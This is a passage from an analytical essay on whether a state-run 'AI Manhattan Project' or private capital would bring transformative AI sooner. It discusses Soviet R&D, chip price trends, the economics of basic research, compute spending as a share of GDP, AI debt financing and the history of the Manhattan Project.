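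Defenders of a state project have a weaker reply on procurement. Aschenbrenner admits that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was at the start of the Manhattan Project. Agencies usually have to commit ordinary federal money within the fiscal year, and they often begin a year under temporary budgets that freeze new work. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep until it needs it, though they note that Congress dislikes giving up control over spending. They would also leave daily decisions to the companies. Both ideas might help, but by making the project less like a government programme.

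Officials may not want transformative AI at all. Lovely points out that governments have to weigh growth against stability, and a national project would let them stop development as well as speed it up. Harris and Harris want the United States to be able to choose not to build superintelligence if nobody could control it. Aschenbrenner thinks that fear of China would overcome such doubts. Axios (2025) found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, but also a preference for leaving the industry alone, so a government that wanted to beat China would not necessarily run the laboratories itself.

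### Is a national project inevitable?

The reply to Aschenbrenner that compared AI with electricity also explains why armies rarely need to own a whole industry. A bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a government can leave those industries open and keep only the last few steps of building the bomber secret. Nuclear weapons are an exception. If AI turns out to be an all-purpose input that each user combines with its own data and tools, the armed forces can buy it like everyone else and hide only what they do with it.

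One commenter replied that training a frontier model requires a huge cluster of advanced chips, and that electricity has no comparable bottleneck. A state could control that cluster to keep rivals out, much as it controls uranium enrichment. It would then have a strong reason to protect the finished model, since a thief who copied it could skip the expensive training. This makes heavy government involvement plausible, but not necessarily a merger of the laboratories, because the government could guard private data centres and leave the companies in charge.

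Events so far favour the critics. Dubach reviewed the forecasts in May 2026 and, in an August update, found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and electricity had come true or were on track. Most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports. The closest thing to a project was the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project but did not bring the laboratories together. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to follow by 2028, so his forecast could still come true. As of December 2026, however, that would require much faster change than the past two and a half years have brought.

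Many people who now call for nationalisation want to control or slow AI development, not speed it up. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), argued that the owners should get nothing for their companies and suggested using the Defense Production Act, although Congress would first have to restore the power to seize property. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the plan. President Trump has also talked about public stakes, but as a partnership (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees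 with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). A government that took over the companies for Ackerman's or Sanders's reasons would have all the powers that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for a race, but would probably use some of them to slow the companies down.

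## The case that the economic system makes little difference

The arguments for private capital and for a state project both assume that the choice between them greatly affects when transformative AI arrives. Some people doubt this, arguing that rivalry between countries would push any government to build AI, that the price of chips determined the date regardless of who was in charge, or that governments and companies do different parts of the work and neither would make much progress alone. These arguments are independent, so one can fail without the others.

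### Rivalry between countries

In the 2024 forum exchange about Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Grunewald pointed to the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist yet developed nuclear and biological weapons, missiles and spacecraft, and handled dangerous technology no more safely than capitalist countries did. He added that in 1980 it spent a larger share of GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. Lovely replied that the philosopher David Chalmers, whom he had interviewed for the article, had similarly said that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI.

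Grunewald's claim about spending is probably correct. American estimates from the mid-1980s put the Soviet share of GNP above those of the other three countries for more than a decade. The exact figures are uncertain. Schneider's study of Soviet science policy, *Research and Development Management* (1994), gives the official share for 1989 as 4.7 per cent, but reports that two specialists who thought the statisticians had counted some spending twice put it at 3.5 per cent. Despite the larger share, Soviet spending that year was about $70 billion at the official exchange rate, just over half the American level.

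Rivalry can lead a non-capitalist government to spend heavily on technology. Some estimates in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *R&D indicators* (2015) attribute 60 to 80 per cent of Soviet-era R&D spending to the military-industrial complex, where profit played little part.

The difference in speed would be small, though, only if governments also turned the money into working technology about as well as companies do. The Soviet Union did this for satellites and hydrogen bombs, which Schneider calls exceptions. Most Soviet research took place in ministry institutes separate from the factories. By some estimates, only about 4 per cent of research staff and money were inside the enterprises that would use the results. Institutes competed for the same budget, so they hid their work from one another and often duplicated it. A larger staff usually brought a larger budget, so directors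 had a reason to hire even people they didn't need. Inventors could expect little reward, because the country had no patent or royalty system like those in the West.

Governments would also have to compete in AI early on, and during the Cold War they mostly competed in other fields. The National Research Council puts American federal funding for computer science research at less than $10 million in 1960, three years after Sputnik. It reached almost $1 billion by 1995, but only part of that went to AI. Rivalry pushes governments harder once someone has shown that a technology works, because they then know what they are trying to match. It would probably have led a state-directed country to copy ChatGPT quickly, but not necessarily to build it first.

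Market economies have military rivals too. American companies compete with one another while the US government competes with China's, so the country faces both commercial and military pressure. One commenter in the forum exchange accepted that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but doubted that the gap was large enough to make the economic system a useful focus for people worried about existential risk. That claim is more modest and more plausible. The Soviet example makes it likely that a world of planned economies would have built advanced AI eventually, but it gives little reason to think that the date would have been similar.

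### Cheap chips and plentiful data

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a program called AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate in that year's main image-recognition competition was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The result turned the field towards deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of adjustable settings. Most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s, but the Toronto team had the advantage of 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. On this view, deep learning arrived when computation and data became cheap enough, and neither governments nor private investors could have brought it about much sooner.

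The argument depends on how quickly the price of computation fell. In 1997 the fastest computer in the world was ASCI Red, which cost about $50 million, belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and performed a little over 10^12 operations per second. The two graphics cards of 2012 had a peak speed of about 3 × 10^12. Matching them in 1997 would have taken roughly $150 million of equipment, compared with $1,000 in 2012. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 150,000 in 15 years, halving slightly more often than once a year. The comparison is rough, because ASCI Red did more precise arithmetic and included much more memory and networking.

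If the price halves every year, a richer funder gains

years gained = log₂(budget multiple)

Ten times the money brings the date forward by only a little over three years, and a thousand times the money by only about ten, because everyone else soon gets the same computation for less. This is a strong reason to doubt that the funder mattered much before 2012.

Progress in other parts of computing also depended on better hardware. According to the National Research Council, speech recognition reached personal computers late partly because hidden Markov models, the statistical method behind it, needed faster processors and more memory. Researchers used defence money in the 1960s to develop methods for shading three-dimensional images. These methods reached consumer products in the 1990s, but customers who could pay for more powerful machines had access to them much earlier.

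In 1997 the American government owned a computer roughly large enough to train AlexNet, 15 years before anyone did. At the efficiency of the Toronto team's graphics cards, this machine, ASCI Red, which the government used to simulate nuclear weapons, could have done the training in about 18 days. Connecting thousands of processors for the task would have been difficult, and the true figure might have been several times higher. Getting the photographs would have been harder, since the web was small, but a government could have paid people to scan and label a million pictures.

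The government had no reason to try, because few researchers believed in large neural networks and nobody would have reserved a $50 million computer for them. Cheap graphics cards let a small university team test the unpopular idea without asking anyone for much money. The chip-price argument therefore describes what happened fairly well, but it does not establish a hard limit. No state knew the method, but one that did could have been more than a decade early.

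The economic system also affects the price of chips, which the argument takes as given. Games made graphics cards a mass product, and competing manufacturers improved them every year or two. The Soviet Union had many engineers but fell behind in computers. The system made little difference before 2012 only if chips would have become cheap about as quickly without a large consumer market, and the Soviet record suggests they would not have.

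Falling chip prices explain much less of the progress after 2012. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26, about 200 million times as much. If chip performance per dollar improved 1.49 times a year, the recent rate, better chips would account for a factor of about 180 over those 13 years. Most of the remaining factor of roughly a million came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Chip prices still limited what each dollar could buy, but somebody had to decide to spend far more. This argument does not show whether a government would have made that decision sooner or later than companies did.

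### Why firms neglect early research

The claim that governments and companies suit different stages of the work rests on economic theory. Richard Nelson pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that basic research often produces knowledge useful in many industries, while the firm that pays for it works in only a few. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would earn $50 million across the economy, but the firm could keep only $6 million. The firm would turn the project down, even though the economy as a whole would gain $40 million.

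Kenneth Arrow (1962) added that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge an idea until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. Investors also cannot fully insure themselves against the risk that research fails. Arrow concluded that a free market would spend too little on research, and that the shortfall would be largest for the most basic research. A government does not need to keep the gains from an idea, since it benefits when any firm in the country uses the idea.

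Delay is a related problem, and it is easier to measure. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies it with cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, which takes much more time if most of them would live for ten years without it than if they would die within a year. The patent usually runs from the date the company files for it, so after a long trial it may have little time left when the drug goes on sale. In prostate cancer, for example, a private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not.

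The study compared the number of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. When the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Cancers that had spread, with a survival rate of about 10 per cent, had nearly 12,000 trials, while cancers that had not spread, with a rate of about 70 per cent, had about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

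This pattern could have another explanation, such as a lack of good ideas for treating early cancers. Budish and colleagues tested this with leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators often accept changes in blood and bone marrow as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies do not have to wait for survival data. If science or demand explained the shortage of trials, blood cancers with high survival rates should also have had fewer trials, but they did not. Among cancers that kill quickly, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials.

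A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6 per cent fewer public trials and about 13 per cent fewer private ones, so delay deterred companies about one and a half times as much as public funders. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that had a known sponsor and lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded. The main weakness of this comparison is that sponsor data were missing for about half of all trials.

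The cancer study is good evidence that companies avoid slow projects, but it applies only partly to AI. It does not separate the effect of patents from ordinary corporate impatience, and patents matter far less in AI than in medicine. It also does not directly test Nelson's point about knowledge that spreads to other firms. Governments avoided slow projects too, though less strongly. Judging by this evidence, AI companies will probably neglect ideas that need 20 years and invest heavily in models they can sell months after training.

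The history of computing fits the theory quite well. The National Research Council notes that the companies that did the most long-range research were those that could keep the gains, usually because they dominated a market. AT&T had a legal telephone monopoly, and its customers in effect funded Bell Laboratories through their bills. IBM also supported basic research while it dominated computing, then tied the work more closely to its products as competition grew. Competition may therefore speed up the last stages of a technology's development and slow the first ones. The personal computer is an exception to the need for public money, since industry did most of the work, notably at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Apple.

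### Who paid for deep learning's ingredients

Deep learning needed fast chips, a way to program them, and large amounts of data. Both governments and companies paid for these, often at different times.

Graphics chips began with public research. Defence agencies supported Ivan Sutherland's pioneering work on virtual reality at Harvard. A few firms, including General Electric, started programmes but soon realised that products were many years away. DARPA and the National Science Foundation then paid for graphics research at universities such as Utah and North Carolina. Companies returned when they had something to sell. Nvidia, which three engineers founded in 1993, earned its money from video game players, whose purchases funded most of the later improvement in the chips.

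Early graphics chips were hard to use for anything except graphics. At Stanford, Ian Buck and colleagues, funded partly by DARPA, developed Brook, a programming language for running general calculations on them. Buck then went to Nvidia, where he led work on CUDA, the software that AlexNet's creators used. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and supported it for years before it had a large market outside graphics. Such patient private investment should be rare under Nelson's theory, but Nvidia could keep the gains because CUDA ran only on its chips.

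Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, built ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's photographs, by collecting pictures from the internet and paying online workers to label them. They had research grants from Google and Microsoft and some support from the National Science Foundation, but Li has said that all the federal grant proposals she wrote for the project failed. Universities and small grants kept it going, and her team gave the data away, so ImageNet is poor evidence for either government foresight or the profit motive.

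Governments played a larger part in creating the internet, which supplied ImageNet's pictures and most of the text that language models learn from. The National Science Foundation built the network that followed the ARPANET. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the government-funded European physics laboratory, and Marc Andreessen worked on an early browser as a student at a centre that the foundation sponsored. But companies and ordinary users produced nearly all the material that made the web useful for training AI.

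Extreme-ultraviolet lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest features on chips. Japanese and American researchers began work on it in the 1980s, at companies and at American government laboratories. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel agreed to pay the laboratories about $250 million to continue. ASML, a Dutch company, spent many more years and billions of euros, with help from its largest customers, developing a machine that worked reliably in a factory. Chips made this way went on sale only around 2019, after AlexNet was trained. Nvidia's A100, which developers used for many large models in the early 2020s, was also made without the technology, so it has mattered to frontier AI only for the past few years.

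The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks histories like these show that governments do much more than fund neglected research. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments often take the biggest risks in new technologies, create new markets, and then let private companies keep the profits. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies with public origins. Evidence from the National Research Council partly supports this view for computing in general, where more than half of the papers cited in patent applications acknowledged government funding.

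The Italian writer Alberto Mingardi replied in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015) that many of these successes were side effects. Governments wanted weapons and military communications, and entrepreneurs later found commercial uses that no official had planned. He also objected that public funding of a technology does not prove that private investors would never have funded it. He seems mostly right about intentions. In the case of the ARPANET, the National Research Council says that few people could have predicted the popularity of email, let alone the Web. This weakens the case for a crash programme more than the case for public research, because broad funding with loose aims produced useful surprises that a project with one fixed goal might have missed.

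Mazzucato's evidence still makes it hard to credit private capital alone with the speed of AI so far. Without public research, companies would probably have waited longer for the internet, for trained people and perhaps for neural networks themselves, which public grants helped to support when funding was scarce. Cheap graphics chips, in turn, might have taken much longer without companies. But these past contributions do not make the two arrangements equally fast from now on, which would require the remaining work to need both as well. If transformative AI mainly needs larger versions of current methods, the remaining work offers quick returns, and companies already do that kind of work eagerly. If it needs ideas that will take decades to pay off, public money could matter a great deal again, although the largest AI companies may now be rich enough to fund some of that research themselves,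 as AT&T once did.

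## How much money and compute each side can raise

Supporters of a state AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which show how much a government can spend on a high priority. AI companies now spend more than either programme did, even relative to the size of the economy.

### Spending as a share of GDP

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, puts peak annual spending at 0.4 per cent of US GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 per cent for Apollo. Those shares of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

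Private investment booms have taken larger shares of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), a note from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, puts telecoms investment at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000. Justin Fox, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), calculated that American railway investment averaged 2.4 per cent of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and came close to 6 per cent early in that period. He also cited the analyst Jens Nordvig's estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue, that AI data centres took 0.8 per cent of GDP in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025.

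*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had planned for 2026, as of October, at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is about 2.3 per cent of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, almost three times Apollo's peak share.

| Programme or boom | Year | Share of US GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% | Government spending on the project |
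| Apollo | Peak year | 0.8% | All of NASA's spending |
| Telecoms | 2000 | 1.2% | Investment in telecoms and fibre |
| Railways | Early 1870s | Nearly 6% | Investment by railway companies |
| AI data centres | 2024 | 0.8% | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue |
| AI data centres | 2025 | 1.3% | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue |
| Four largest cloud and internet companies | 2026 | About 2.3% | All their capital expenditure, worldwide |

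Other writers give quite different figures, mostly because they count different things. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9 per cent of GDP. He appears to have divided the project's whole cost, about $2 billion, by GDP for 1945 alone. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) gives a peak of nearly 5 per cent for the years around 2000, but that covers all investment in information technology, including office computers and software.

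Estimates for AI vary in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This figure leaves out foreign sites and counts only the spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) reaches 3.5 per cent by including all software investment, much of which has little to do with AI. Apricitas also notes that American companies import most of the hardware. Since imports do not count towards GDP, AI investment contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4 per cent annualised GDP growth in the latest quarter it covers. The shares in the table therefore compare spending with GDP, and do not measure how much of GDP comes from AI.

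Comparisons of total cost understate the effort behind the old programmes, even after adjusting for inflation. The procurement software company Lightsource puts the cost of Apollo over 13 years at $25.8 billion at the time, or about $309 billion in today's money, and the cost of the Manhattan Project at a little over $30 billion. Fitzgerald's four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would match Apollo's total in four or five months. But the American economy now produces about five times as much as it did in 1966, so a government making the same effort today would have far more to spend. The share of GDP in the peak year is a better guide to what a country might do again because it shows how much of its output the country was willing to give up, though it leaves out how long the country kept up the effort.

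### What Apollo-level spending would buy

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it spent at the Apollo program's peak rate for three years and put the country's AI chips under one project.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year. Four-fifths of this, about $195 billion, goes on hardware, and the rest on other costs.
2. Chips give 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year. The second year's money therefore buys 1.3 times as much as the first year's, and the third year's buys 1.69 times as much. Together the three years buy 3.99 times as much as the first year alone, or as much as $779 billion would have bought at first-year prices.
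3. Each of those dollars buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip when it works with 16-bit numbers. All the chips together can do 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
4. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives 1.5 × 10^29 operations.
5. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Berg and Ho assume that they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, which leaves 5.9 × 10^28.
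6. The chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of the training. This brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run of publicly known size was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The national run would be about 240 times as large and would use every chip from all three years at once, leaving none for customers or experiments.

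Berg and Ho made a second estimate from the trend in Nvidia's sales. If American companies kept buying chips at the expected rate, they would spend an average of about $230 billion a year and end up with the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say these could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, although the assumptions listed above would give a little under 2 × 10^29, their headline figure. By this estimate, private buyers were already on course in mid-2025 to spend about as much as the Apollo-sized budget. The project would go faster mainly because one organisation would have all the chips and could use them for a single run.

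Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would complete a very large training run about two years before private companies, but this depends on how fast private runs would have grown. The project's run would be about 10,000 times the size of the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the largest private runs grow fourfold a year, companies reach that size in late 2029, two years after the national project. At fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI now gives for language models, they reach it around the end of 2028, about one year after the project.

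Pooling compute, without any extra money or electricity, would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have. Berg and Ho count this as about a year of progress, since the largest training runs grow by roughly that factor each year.

#### Electricity and other obstacles

Berg and Ho estimate that a single run of this size needs 7.4 gigawatts of power in one place, more than New York City uses on average. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months. At that pace, one site would reach 7.4 gigawatts around late 2028.

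Berg and Ho thought a government could power a large AI project sooner. Developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could send that electricity to the project. It could also expand the sites under way at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, using about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. They expected the Defense Production Act to let the government requisition nearby power plants, but the Act no longer grants that authority, so emergency orders from the energy secretary look like a more realistic route.

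The power estimate may also be too low. Berg and Ho appear to have reduced the electricity requirement in proportion to the 40 per cent utilisation. Chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical performance usually draw much more than 40 per cent of their maximum power, so the project could need closer to 15 gigawatts. Supplying that much to one site would be much harder, though the project could split the run across several.

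Berg and Ho give several reasons to doubt their own conclusion. They assume ample money and political support, and they leave out how a sudden increase in demand would affect chip prices. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips when the project needed them. Some steps also have to happen in sequence, since developers test methods on smaller runs before risking a large one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than the company expected.

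The most serious problem is probably that a national project that used all its compute for one training run would learn little beforehand about how to do it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies use much of their compute for experiments that show which training methods work, and Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models despite its size. Setting aside half the chips for experiments would halve the size of the run, but at current growth rates that would set the project back only about five or six months, and the model would probably be better.

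### The same comparison in late 2026

Since Berg and Ho wrote, private spending has grown much faster than they assumed. Apollo's peak share of GDP would now be about $256 billion a year. The four companies spend that much in less than four months.

Only part of their money goes to AI in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of this kind of spending happens in the United States. At that share, the four companies' plans come to a little over $500 billion, or 1.6 per cent of GDP. That is still twice Apollo's share, and it leaves out smaller cloud companies.

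More important for the speed of research, much of the compute serves customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like social media feeds and smaller companies' models.

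A government could outspend any one AI laboratory. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An Apollo-sized budget would be about five times OpenAI's, although the comparison is rough because the laboratories mostly rent their chips.

But a government that bought chips on the open market would compete with the companies for a limited supply. Apricitas reported in early 2026 that the price of computer memory had more than tripled in a year, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of that year. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. New public money would mostly push prices higher unless the government also used priority orders, which would take chips from the companies.

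Of the two advantages in Berg and Ho's calculation, then, the advantage in money has largely disappeared, but the advantage from pooling compute remains. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The total of 6.1 million is about three and a half times what OpenAI had. If a leading laboratory's compute grows four- or fivefold a year, pooling would give it this much compute roughly nine to eleven months sooner.

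A state that also shut down the laboratories' products could put all 6.1 million chips into research, seven times what OpenAI used for research. That would be worth 14 to 17 months, but the project would have no customers, so the government would have to pay for all of it. The gains from pooling compute and from shutting down products each happen only once. A pooled project would start further ahead, but if its compute then grew threefold a year while a private leader's would have grown fourfold, the private leader would have caught up after a little over four years.

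The companies are also pooling some compute themselves. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic could hold 80 per cent of the world's AI compute within five years if they keep growing faster than the industry. A government that merged the laboratories at that point would gain less than it would today. If the leader already had 40 per cent of the laboratories' chips, for instance, pooling would save only seven or eight months.

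Public money could matter again once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips. Their compute can then grow only as fast as the world's supply of new chips, which has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024. You calculated that keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling investment every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would be over $4 trillion by 2029, or about 12 per cent of American GDP. Private investors do not seem to plan such increases. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives forecasts that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same in each of the following three years.

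Only governments at war have spent on this scale. Tunguz puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8 per cent of GDP in 1944. But chip factories take years to build, so a government would probably have to start well before private investment stopped growing.

### How long private investors can keep paying

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own earnings, but they may soon be unable to. Between 2023 and early 2026, capital expenditure at five of them grew about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23 per cent. On those trends, Epoch AI expected capital expenditure to exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

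The results for that quarter came close. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. For the quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion came partly from a European fine and a large purchase of stock, so it overstates the trend a little. All four companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, but the companies have to pay builders in cash.

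Companies fill the gap with outside money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-centre operators together are borrowing more than the British government.

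So far investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors asked for 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5 per cent on the debt it does not. Another $15.2 billion paid for data centres, with Google guaranteeing some of the rent.

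Campbell Hutcheson concludes in the Epoch AI article that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. He has good evidence for the near term, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown greatly. But the loans became cheap because suppliers guaranteed them, and a customer's financial trouble would also hurt its supplier. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a major buyer and could owe the lenders as much as $29 billion.

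The Bank of England raised a similar concern in November 2026. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the system was now more likely to spread to others. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers' debts, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments total just over $4 trillion. The Bank did not predict a crash, but it reported repeated swings in how much investors expected AI companies to earn.

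Earlier booms ended abruptly. Railway investment fell to 0.3 per cent of GDP in the depression after the crisis of 1893, and housing investment fell from 6.2 per cent in early 2006 to 3 per cent by the end of 2008. Slok thinks AI spending could fall about as fast as it has risen, by around 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year. Fox adds that tracks and cables from earlier booms stayed useful for decades, but AI chips from 2025 will probably be worth little within ten years.

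A crash would slow AI development, but perhaps by less than you would expect from the fall in spending. In the example from the first section, a developer that froze its spending reached the next 16-fold increase in effective compute about ten months late. If its spending halved and stayed there, it would be about 16 months late. In a crash, though, weaker companies would give up their chips. If the leading laboratories still had enough money, they could rent those chips cheaply, since they used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

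### How much a government could pay

Congress could afford an Apollo-sized project. It would cost $256 billion a year, which is about $1,900 per American household and a little over a quarter of the $917 billion defence appropriation that Lightsource cites. Matching the $740 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 would take about four-fifths of that appropriation. Borrowing that much would add some 40 per cent to the roughly $1.8 trillion that the federal government borrowed in the 2025 fiscal year.

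The Bank of England reports that government debt is rising as a share of GDP around the world, and that the interest rates governments pay to borrow are near two-decade highs in several rich countries. The Bank thinks AI investment may be helping to push those rates up, because companies and governments are competing for the same savings. If so, more borrowing by AI companies would make a rival state project more expensive.

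A government still borrows more cheaply than an AI company. The safest part of Anthropic's chip loan pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. On $100 billion of chips, that difference would come to $1 billion a year, and a four-point difference to $4 billion. If the chips last six years, as Alphabet expects of its servers, they would lose about $17 billion a year in value. Cheap borrowing saves a government little compared with the cost of replacing the chips.

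Elections are a harder problem, because voters elect the whole House of Representatives every two years. A three-year state project would face at least one congressional election, and a new majority could cut its budget. Companies' investors can change their minds even faster, but when one lender pulls out another may step in, as the range of banks, insurers and private funds behind Anthropic's programme suggests, whereas a state project depends on a single Congress. Its funding would be safest if voters saw AI as a matter of national survival, as Aschenbrenner expected and Berg and Ho assumed they would.

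Public money would make the most difference if private investors pulled out, because the government could then buy chips and hire staff that nobody else was competing for. But such a crash would cut tax receipts and leave the government with other people to rescue. The Bank of England warns that rising debt has already reduced governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

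## What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and later programmes show

Money alone does not explain why the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, shows that the US government spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology between 1975 and 1980. That matched Apollo's average annual spending but produced no comparable result. Whether a state could repeat the success of the bomb and the Moon landing with AI therefore depends on what else those two programmes had.

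### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt tentatively approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The Army tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, three and a half years after the first approval.

Physicists had already done much of the science. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and within months several laboratories had shown that each split releases extra neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Their estimate of about a pound was much too low, but their reasoning was sound. Chemists at Berkeley discovered plutonium early in 1941. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, a few weeks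 before Roosevelt's final approval. The remaining work was mostly production, an enormous task because nobody had made more than a tiny quantity of either bomb material.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not know which production method would work, so he paid for several at once. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 by using magnets, by forcing a gas through porous barriers, and by heating a liquid. None of these methods worked well enough alone, so in 1945 the Army fed the output of one plant into the next. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory also worked on two bomb designs. In 1944 its scientists learned that plutonium from the reactors would explode too early in the simpler design, which fired one piece into another. They moved most of their effort to implosion, which squeezes the metal from all sides.

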